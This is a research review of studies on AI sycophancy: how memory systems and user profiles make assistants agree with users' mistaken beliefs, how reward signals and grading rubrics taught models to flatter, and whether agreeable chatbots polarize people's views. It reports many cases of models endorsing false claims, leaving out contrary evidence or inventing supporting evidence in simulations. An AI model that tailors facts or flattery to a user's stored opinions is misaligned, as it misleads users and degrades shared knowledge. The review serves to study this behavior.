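In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Tameez (2026) reported that ChatGPT endorsed a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory did significantly change the structure of answers, including how they cited government websites. But memory can change answers for nonpolitical reasons. For example, ChatGPT might remember that a user lives in Cleveland and give her the address of the county election board. To detect political tailoring, researchers have to compare the answers that Democrats and Republicans get with memory on, then check whether the gap shrinks with memory off.

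A four-day study of 160 people can't show how much answers differ between users in general, especially on subjects other than an election. That would require a larger version of the study, in which thousands of people with months or years of chat history ask several assistants about disputed facts, and researchers record which facts and sources each answer includes and omits. The companies hold the conversation histories, but researchers would have to ask users how they vote.

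## How memory and user profiles make models more agreeable

Memory changes how an assistant structures its answers, and researchers have found that it usually also makes the assistant agree with its user more often. The size of this second effect varies widely between models and kinds of question.

### From a passing remark to a stored belief

Memory software takes statements from a conversation, condenses them into notes or a profile, retrieves the notes later and places them before the user's next question. Each step can make a passing opinion look more settled than it was.

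Suppose a man who has just read about a shooting grumbles to his assistant that the police must be hiding half the murders in his city. The assistant replies that the health department's own count, based on death certificates, nearly matches the police figure. He changes the subject. The software then saves a note, "User believes the police undercount murders", and leaves out his mood and the assistant's reply. When it condenses its notes, it combines this one with an old complaint about a speeding ticket and describes him as "skeptical of police statistics", treating two moments of irritation as a trait.

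Three months later he asks whether the city is getting safer. This system, like some others, searches for notes that resemble the question, and it finds the one about crime figures. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the leading assistants usually put all the notes into the system prompt instead, so that note would be there even if he had asked about schools. The software may also instruct the model to personalize its answer. The model now has his question and his opinion of crime figures, but no sign that anyone ever gave him contrary evidence.

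### What the notes leave out

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the problem to extraction, the step in which a memory system makes notes from a conversation. The researchers built a benchmark called MIST from 598 questions about science, medicine and morality. For each question, language models wrote a conversation in which a user held a misconception that pointed to a particular wrong answer. The researchers then asked a model the question with no context, with the full conversation, or with a commercial memory system's notes on it. They counted how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no context.

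On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it had the full conversation. With notes from a memory system instead, it switched 18.1% (Zep), 34.3% (MemOS) or 41.2% (Mem0) of the time. Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, or about 47 tokens, per moral question. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. That increase, two or three extra errors per hundred questions, matters more for a shared factual baseline. Stored opinions seem to influence the model much more when a question has no textbook answer.

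Mem0 mostly records what the user said, so its rate on moral questions was about the same whether the assistant in the original conversation had supported the misconception (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). Zep keeps more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back. Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake, but that would not help the man who changed the subject.

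When Bensal and colleagues replaced the notes with summaries, sycophancy fell by roughly half, and shorter summaries were not consistently worse than longer ones, so shortening the conversation was not the main cause. How the software presents the text also mattered. Labeling a full conversation as memories raised the sycophancy rate on moral questions from 12.6% to 21.4%.

Memory can also help a user who knows more than the model. When the stored belief was correct and the model was initially wrong, the notes led it to the right answer in about 40% of science cases and 87% of moral cases with Mem0 or MemOS.

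### Two weeks of real conversations

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations, whereas those in MIST were written by language models. For two weeks, 38 American college students asked a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models a student's whole conversation, a profile condensed from it, or no context.

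They measured agreement using ten everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be at fault. Each ended with a version of "Was I wrong?" A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

With no user context, the agreement rate ranged from 30% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a profile raised it by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1. Llama's rate rose by 25 points when it had the whole conversation. So profiles increased agreement in three of the five models, and some form of user context did so in four. Penn State's press release, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, gives only the count of four.

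It isn't clear that the models were responding to personal details about the students. Unrelated conversations that contained no such details also made three of the models more agreeable, by 5 to 15 points. A model's accuracy in describing a student's personality made no significant difference to how agreeable it was. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues suspect may have mattered more than the personal details.

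The results were different when the researchers tested whether models mirrored students' political views. They asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one possible government policy on each of ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without access to the student's conversation. The student then rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. On average, the conversation made no significant difference. But when a model could describe a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored a quarter to half a point higher than when it could infer nothing.

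The students had mostly asked about coursework, writing and everyday life, yet GPT-4.1 Mini described the politics of 71% of them at least somewhat accurately, and Claude did so for 45%. So an assistant may be able to tailor political answers to people who have never discussed politics with it. Jain and colleagues did not test profiles on the political questions, so the 45-point rise applies only to personal advice.

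### Profiles that match the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tested profiles on a wider range of claims. They wrote 3,298 messages for 953 fictional users. Each message contained a claim about facts, morals, the user, the user's work or the nature of AI. Each of 14 models answered the same messages with and without a one-paragraph profile. As before, their grader counted only inappropriate agreement.

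A matching profile placed directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile had little effect, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message. The effect was weaker when 32,000 tokens of math, science and coding questions separated the profile from the message, with the rate only 2.42 points above the level with no added context.

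Those technical questions alone lowered agreement slightly, whereas unrelated conversations raised it in Jain's study. The two teams used different filler text and mostly different models, so it is unclear whether long conversations in themselves increase agreement. The profile effects in Jain's study were much larger, probably partly because it instructed models to personalize and used only personal conflicts. The Meta figure is a better guide to claims in general, but it still comes from a stress test, and real profiles may be sparse or unrelated to the question.

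Profiles seem to matter more than retrieved conversations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately and together in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*. On a five-point scale of resistance to sycophancy, a profile lowered scores by about 2.1 points and retrieved conversations by about 0.6. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side. However, their scale measures how far an answer moves from a general answer toward the user's preferences, so it is worse than the Meta grader at separating bad agreement from reasonable adaptation.

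Wang and colleagues also measured what the models left out. They asked 100 open-ended questions on behalf of 50 invented people and identified which suggestions would be useful to each person. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful suggestions without a profile and 34% with one. All 13 models omitted more useful suggestions with a profile, and some omissions varied with the person's age, gender or health. The study tested advice on personal decisions, not facts about public affairs, but profiles could similarly affect which facts people hear.

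### Why some benchmarks report failure rates near 100%

*PersistBench* reports that the median model failed on about 97% of its sycophancy samples. Each of the 200 samples pairs a set of memories with a question that deserves a neutral, factual answer. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find pairings that made several models fail, then kept those that also made other models fail. They gave each model three attempts at each sample and counted the sample as a failure if any attempt was sycophantic.

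The three-attempt rule makes the figure hard to compare with other studies, but the figure still implies a minimum failure rate for a single attempt. If the average chance of failure on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one failure in three is at most 1 − (1 − p)³. A result of 97% therefore means p is at least 69%. For GPT-5.2, which did best with 59%, p is at least 26%. These rates are still high, but the questions were selected for difficulty, and ordinary users would see much lower rates.

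*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 1,700 questions. Adding memory lowered their scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Just under a quarter of the questions tested sycophancy, and the rest tested whether models repeated themselves or brought up personal details for no reason. On questions containing factual mistakes related to the user's profile, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the mistake fell from 81 out of 100 to between 38 and 44, depending on the memory system.

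This effect on factual answers is much larger than the one Bensal and colleagues found. GPT-4o-mini is a weaker model than GPT-5.2, and the questions in *OP-Bench* invited agreement with the mistake, whereas MIST used neutral multiple-choice questions. Memory therefore seems most likely to distort a factual answer when the user also repeats the mistaken belief in the question.

Hu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention, the weights that language models give to different parts of their input. Per token, the models gave memories more than twice as much attention as they gave the user's question. The memory systems also retrieved notes for questions on unrelated subjects. High attention doesn't prove that a note caused a particular answer, but these findings help explain why irrelevant notes can be so influential.

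### Advice and debate

More information about a user doesn't always make a model more deferential. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models descriptions of invented users, covering traits such as age, education and personality. Another model compared the personalized replies with generic ones, so 50% would mean no difference.

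On requests for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. Knowing about the user seems to have helped the models suggest a different diagnosis. A model could, for example, suggest that a user's conflict with a colleague had more to do with her own perfectionism than with the colleague.

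In debates, by contrast, the personalized reply was more open to the user's position in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl argue that a model acting as an advisor uses personal information to challenge the user, while one acting as a peer uses it to find common ground. They also ran ten-round debates between two copies of one model. The defending copy abandoned its position significantly more often when rebuttals drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience, but not when it was given a description of its opponent.

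Kelley and Riedl also tested models on conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. Personalization made the replies warmer but did not change how the models assigned blame. The most likely reason for the difference from Jain and colleagues' results is that Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the personal descriptions. They also did not find that the descriptions systematically increased sycophancy on factual exam questions, where a user's objection mattered more than who the user was. This doesn't contradict MIST, because the descriptions contained traits, not beliefs about the subject of the question.

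### How training teaches a model to agree

A profile gives a model a cue, but training largely determines how the model responds to it. The best-known failure happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o for ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

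OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and the users who tried the update liked it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

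Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for the idea that models learn flattery from people who prefer it. They graded how agreeable replies were in three collections of human preferences. Raters' preferred replies were more agreeable than the alternatives more often than they were less agreeable, by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness.

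Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right. When the user made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for whichever reply they like. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries and slightly favored the less agreeable reply. So a developer's choice of raters and instructions can affect how much agreement the model learns. Even a weak preference could matter if training optimizes for it strongly enough, though the Meta group did not test this by training models on these datasets.

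Developers also use language models as graders, and well-meaning grading criteria can reward agreement. The Meta group had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with rubrics that emphasized each value or its opposite.

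After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.88% when the rubric emphasized the chosen values and 36.93% when it emphasized their opposites, a gap of 2.95 points. A neutral rubric produced 37.89%, so emphasizing the values added about two points. The gap was 0.34 points after ten steps and grew at every later check. But the researchers had picked values likely to reward sycophancy, and among 20 values chosen at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows how a rubric can teach a model to agree, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

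### Repairs and what they cost

Turning memory off would remove the cue, but it would also remove useful facts such as the user's allergies and employer. Researchers therefore measure both how much sycophancy a repair prevents and how well it preserves useful memories. Bensal and colleagues tried three repairs on Mem0. The first warned the model that memories might be opinions or misconceptions, the second included the assistant's messages when extracting notes, and the third replaced the notes with a summary of both sides of the conversation. The recall column shows accuracy on a separate test of remembering facts from long conversations.

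| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral questions | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning to the model | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries did best on every measure, so a system can remember users without making the model this much more sycophantic. But they aren't ready for everyday use, because the researchers' version couldn't update old summaries when new information contradicted them. Including the assistant's messages often led the software to record the assistant's correction as the user's belief, so a profile could list the man as both trusting and distrusting the police figures.

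Stricter retrieval can reduce sycophancy but make a model much worse at using helpful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues gradually raised how closely a memory had to resemble the question before the software passed it to the model. At the strictest setting, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having another language model choose the relevant memories barely changed sycophancy, probably because an opinion about the subject of a question looks relevant to it. An automated search for better instructions produced a prompt that balanced the two kinds of failure better. It instructed the model to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

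Fixes applied after retrieval have had similar limits. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the more effective fixes improved *OP-Bench* scores by up to 20%, but often made models up to 8.5% worse at using memories properly. Fixes that preserved memory use improved the scores by 6.7% at most. Wang and colleagues asked models to consider whether they needed the personal information before answering. This nearly eliminated irrelevant personal references in some models, but a model can evidently stop mentioning a profile and still lean toward the user's opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy score, where higher means less sycophantic, rose only from 14.9 to 34.0, compared with 99.8 when it had no information about the user.

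Jain and colleagues suggest showing people which memories influenced an answer and letting them adjust how much the assistant personalizes. They did not test this, but it would at least let the man see and delete the note about police statistics.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a question calls for factual correction. That requires the software to recognize such questions, and many mix facts with personal circumstances. An assistant might reasonably use the man's address to tell him whether his city is getting safer, but the same profile could contain his opinion of the police. Newer benchmarks such as *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore test whether a model can use some memories while ignoring, limiting or updating others. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) calls for tests of filters that act earlier, when the software selects what to store. Such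 a filter could keep the man's address and discard his remark about the police.

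## Whether agreeable advice makes views more extreme

An assistant that agrees with a user because it remembers her opinions affects public knowledge only if the agreement changes what she believes. In theory, such agreement can mislead even a careful reasoner. Experiments with people have given mixed results. In the one that covered the widest range of decisions, an agreeable chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

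### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Suppose two users ask an assistant whether a new policing policy reduced crime. One thinks there is a 60% chance that it did, and the other thinks 40%. The assistant gives each of them three findings that support the side they already lean toward, and each user treats every finding as doubling the odds for that side. The first user's odds that the policy worked rise from 3:2 to 12:1, or about 92%. The second user's fall from 2:3 to 1:12, or about 8%. The gap has grown from 20 points to about 85, although all six findings may be true and both users did the arithmetic correctly. Their mistake was assuming that the assistant would have mentioned any findings on the other side.

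If the first user knows that the assistant would have given anyone three supporting findings, she should ignore them and stay at 60%. More realistically, she might think there is an even chance that the assistant is honest. If a typical finding points the right way two times in three, an honest assistant would give her three supporting findings in a row 8 times in 27 if she is right and once in 27 if she is wrong. A flattering assistant would do so every time. Averaged over the two possibilities, the three findings are only 1.25 times as likely if she is right, so she should move from 60% to about 65%. By the same reasoning, the other user should move from 40% to about 35%. Suspicion prevents most of the added disagreement, but the two users still end up about 30 points apart, up from 20.

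Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such a conversation over 100 rounds. In each round, an undecided user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, chosen at random in proportion to how strongly she believes each side. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. When it replies impartially, it picks one at random. When it replies sycophantically, it reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to invent it. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that every reply is impartial.

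The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled people less often. Although the sycophantic chatbot has no goal of convincing anyone, it reinforces whatever opinion the user happens to express early on, which makes her more likely to express it again. Users who start with identical beliefs can therefore end up certain of opposite answers.

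Chandra and colleagues then tested two remedies. When they allowed the chatbot to report only true evidence, fewer users became sure of the false answer, but sycophancy still made this more common. It helped more to tell users how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and let them work out how often it was doing so. If most replies were sycophantic, users noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the chatbot, which kept them from becoming deluded but also from learning much. A chatbot that was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time still misled users significantly more often than an impartial one.

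Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem. Informed users were more vulnerable to a chatbot that selected true evidence than to one that invented it, probably because selection is harder to detect. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a result in economics in which a prosecutor who chooses what evidence to gather can win more convictions, even though the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing. They also point to two real users, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but kept developing delusions.

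The simulation shows that flattery can mislead a rational person, but not how often it does. The simulated user's only source of information is the chatbot, so no other source can correct her. Chandra and colleagues chose plausible numerical settings. Their estimate that real models are sycophantic 50–70% of the time is probably too high, because it comes from SycEval, which also counts justified agreement.

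### A guessing game with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths (2026) reached a similar theoretical result in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and tested it on people. In their model, a chatbot generates examples that fit the user's guess, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Each user becomes more confident in her initial guess, but the average belief in each possible answer across many users stays exactly the same. A survey that tracked only the average opinion would show no change, even if individuals had become confident of different things.

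The experiment was based on a psychology task from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and received another set of numbers from GPT-5.1. A typical guess might be "increases by two". To confirm this guess, a chatbot could offer 8, 10, 12, which would reveal nothing new, while 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess was too narrow.

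Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned 557 people to five versions of the chatbot. Of those who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% discovered the rule, compared with 14.1% of those whose chatbot deliberately contradicted their guess, 8.4% of those whose chatbot confirmed it, and 5.9% of those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions. Of the fifth group, whose chatbot was told to praise them but not to choose particular numbers, 11.8% discovered the rule, which was no worse than with the ordinary version. This suggests that the choice of examples hindered people more than the flattery did. The ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence about as much as the explicitly sycophantic ones did.

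The task suits the theory unusually well because the true rule was broader than most people's guesses, and confirming examples are least useful in that situation. The experiment also lacked a group that worked without a chatbot, so it shows that people did worse with GPT-5.1 than with random examples, but not that they did worse than they would have with no help.

### Political opinions

The best-known political evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, in which Steve Rathje and colleagues report three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some talked to the ordinary chatbot, others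 to one instructed to validate their views or one instructed to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

The validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, according to Iyer. These changes are small, but they came from a single short conversation. Ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly increase extremity, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

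The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested two behaviors of sycophantic chatbots separately: giving one-sided facts and validating the user. Some versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. Agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views than disagreeable ones did only when the chatbots supplied facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

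So a developer could remove a chatbot's compliments without changing the part that shifts opinions. These experiments measured people's opinions about policy, so they are evidence of polarization. But the mechanism is also relevant to fragmentation, because two people who each hear only the facts on their side end up knowing different facts.

Participants also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Most of them behaved like the user in the worked example who moves from 60% to 92%, because they did not realize that anyone had selected the evidence.

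The effect of disagreeable chatbots is less clear. The abstract of Rathje's 2025 preprint reports that they lowered both extremity and certainty, and Iyer gives the fall in extremity as 2.28 points relative to the control group. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, describe the same experiments more cautiously, writing that chatbots prompted to agree or disagree "sometimes shift reported attitudes". In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot that opposed their views changed their opinions more than people who talked to either of two other kinds. But in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which had 336 participants, people with moderate views seemed easier to persuade, while some with extreme views held firmly to them when the chatbot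 disagreed. This finding comes from the researchers' reading of the conversations, so it is more of a hypothesis than a measured effect. Disagreement probably moderates most people's views a little, but it may not moderate the most extreme ones.

### Quarrels with other people

Many people ask chatbots about disputes with a partner or colleague, where there is no right answer to look up. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied such conflicts in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), published in Science. They first compared 11 models with human advisors and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone.

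In the preprint, Cheng (2025) and her coauthors called this "social sycophancy", meaning affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image. It can occur even when the model contradicts the user, as when someone writes that he thinks he did something wrong and the model assures him that he didn't.

The team then ran experiments, with 2,405 participants in the published version. Participants in one experiment read a sycophantic or non-sycophantic reply to an invented dilemma in which most human judges had thought the user was in the wrong. Participants in another talked to a chatbot about a real conflict of their own. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. One likely reason is that the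 sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

The Decoder reports that two simple countermeasures failed. Replies in a neutral, machine-like tone influenced people's judgment of their own conduct about as much as warm replies did, and telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not protect them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report a result that conflicts with this. In a preregistered test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The comparison group used a neutral chatbot that laid out several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, whereas Cheng's comparison group used one that did not take the user's side. Part of the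 effect that Cheng's team found may therefore come from the comparison group benefiting from hearing they were wrong, rather than from sycophancy doing harm. The two teams also measured different things, and people can become less inclined to contact someone without blaming them more.

Some participants in these experiments always received a sycophantic reply, which real users get only some of the time. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

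### An agreeable chatbot that drew choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann, economists at Carnegie Mellon University, ran the experiment that fits least well with the worry about agreeable advice. In March 2026, they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Another research team had already assembled the set, so the economists could not pick tasks that would favor a particular result. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how much money to put in a stock fund, what a taxpayer owed, and whether they supported a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most tasks involved real money.

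Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they made their final choice without help. For others, they first talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, which was either set up to resemble ordinary ChatGPT (the baseline) or instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning. The conversation opened with a prewritten message that told the chatbot which way they leaned and that they could edit.

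The baseline chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning than one that didn't, and 62% of the considerations it raised were supportive. It was also more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks.

Even so, the baseline chatbot made people's choices less polarized. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions made final choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's choices varied in a task.) Talking to the baseline chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, although the change was statistically significant in only ten, even by a lenient standard. By the same standard, it widened significantly in only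 one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee. The gap narrowed about as much in moral and subjective tasks as in the others.

The more sycophantic version raised supportive considerations 77% of the time. It narrowed the gap by only 0.03 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Adding more agreement canceled the benefit of the advice, so agreement does push people apart, as the theorists predicted. But even this version left people no further apart than no advice did.

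Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, mainly researchers in economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people's choices apart. Only 10% predicted that it would draw choices together by as much as it did, and only six experts predicted this while also expecting sycophancy itself to push choices apart. For this comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann used a smaller estimate of the effect, 0.13 standard deviations, because they had told the experts to think of people's certainty in the three yes-or-no tasks, where choices have little room to vary.

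### How biased advice can still inform people

Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot brought people's views closer together because it told them things they had overlooked. More than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning, and those were the ones the user was least likely to have thought of already. Suppose one person puts the chance that an investment will pay off at 80% and another puts it at 20%. The chatbot gives each of them three points for their own side and two against it. If each had already thought of two of the supporting points and neither of the opposing ones, they learn one new point for their own side and two against it. If every new point doubles or halves the odds, the first person falls to about 67% and the second rises to about 33%, so their views move closer even though the advice favored each person's own side.

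The worked example at the start of this section has a different result because every supporting item there was new and no opposing item reached either user. The more realistic outcome depends on how much a person has already heard. Few people have thought for years about how to divide $3 with a stranger, whereas someone with firm views on gun control has probably heard most of the arguments against them. That may be why the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks but did not significantly change how extreme people's views were in Rathje's.

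Other results from the experiment fit the explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, people who used the baseline chatbot made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Greater sycophancy weakened the narrowing, which rules out the idea that people were recoiling from obvious flattery. Tasks in which people deliberated longer showed no more narrowing than others. Participants who named sycophancy or flattery as a major drawback of AI responded about the same as those who did not, so being aware of the problem seems to have made little difference.

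The baseline chatbot made people more certain of their choices, which is reasonable if they had learned something. The more sycophantic version made them even more certain but appeared to improve their accuracy less. Batista and Griffiths had also found that people grew more confident while making little progress toward the right answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations. About 65% of them were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the exaggerated version. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024. But these models had no user profiles. Profiles made several models much more agreeable in tests by Jain and colleagues, so an assistant that remembers its user might behave more like the exaggerated version than these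 results suggest.

The researchers warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects on matters close to a person's identity or ego. Their 30 tasks included only one question about public policy, which was hypothetical.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the studies are set side by side, because they compared different chatbots with different alternatives.

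| Study | Comparison group | Length of use | Ordinary chatbot | Chatbot made more agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Three rounds | Fewer found the rule | Fewer found the rule |
| Rathje and colleagues | Chat about pets | One short chat | No significant rise in extremity | More extreme and more certain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Non-sycophantic chatbot | One reply or chat | Not compared with no advice | More convinced, less willing to repair |
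| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral chatbot | 12 chats in three weeks | Not tested | No more certain |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | About three minutes per decision | Choices closer together | No significant change |

Whether users of a sycophantic chatbot look harmed can depend on the group they are compared with. Ibrahim and colleagues tested three kinds of chatbot in the same experiment. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than people who used a challenging one, but no more certain than people who used a neutral one. With only the challenging group for comparison, a researcher might have concluded that flattery increases certainty, but it would be equally fair to conclude that challenge reduces it.

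The harmful effects on political opinions came from chatbots that researchers had told to agree. Compared with no relevant advice, ordinary chatbots did not significantly change how extreme people's political opinions were, and they made economic choices more moderate. Only Batista and Griffiths found clear harm from an ordinary chatbot, and they compared it with random examples, which were unusually informative in their game.

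The outcomes also differ, since a person can become more certain without becoming more extreme, and can choose differently without changing any belief about the world. None of the five studies measured whether people with different politics came to disagree more about public facts. The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues measured belief in factual claims, but the researchers told the model which side to argue.

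On current evidence, an ordinary assistant probably does not make the average user's views more extreme in a single conversation, and it may moderate them. An assistant built or prompted to take the user's side can make political views slightly more extreme. If memory makes an ordinary assistant more inclined to take the user's side, the influence premise becomes more plausible for people who use it every day.

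### Whether users want more agreement

Even if today's ordinary chatbots do little harm, companies might make them more agreeable if customers prefer that. In Rathje's experiments, people consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and Cheng's participants were more willing to return to a model that took their side. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabeled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. Of the participants, 54.6% picked the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about a third expected by chance.

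People who picked the agreeable chatbot said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice objective. Many users seem to know that they are giving up some objectivity for comfort.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for extra agreement. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the baseline, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference could be due to chance. Their choice had a small probability of taking effect, so it was not purely hypothetical.

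These findings are compatible if people like some agreement but not too much. Rathje, Cheng and Ibrahim compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one. The purpose of the conversation probably also matters. A person may want sympathy after quarreling with her sister, but she wants the right number when estimating a tax bill. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could say which tasks they wanted help with, they asked for help more often with complex tasks and tasks that had a correct answer, and less often with moral ones.

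A company that followed these preferences would therefore have little reason to make its assistant much more flattering than it is now, or to make it neutral, because the people in Ibrahim's study could have chosen neutrality and mostly didn't. These studies tested only the choice of a chatbot that is kind about a quarrel and, in Rathje's case, a chatbot that adapted to whatever the user already thought. Choosing a chatbot that is kind about a quarrel is a different decision from choosing one that shares your party's politics, which the studies didn't test.

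### Months of use with memory on

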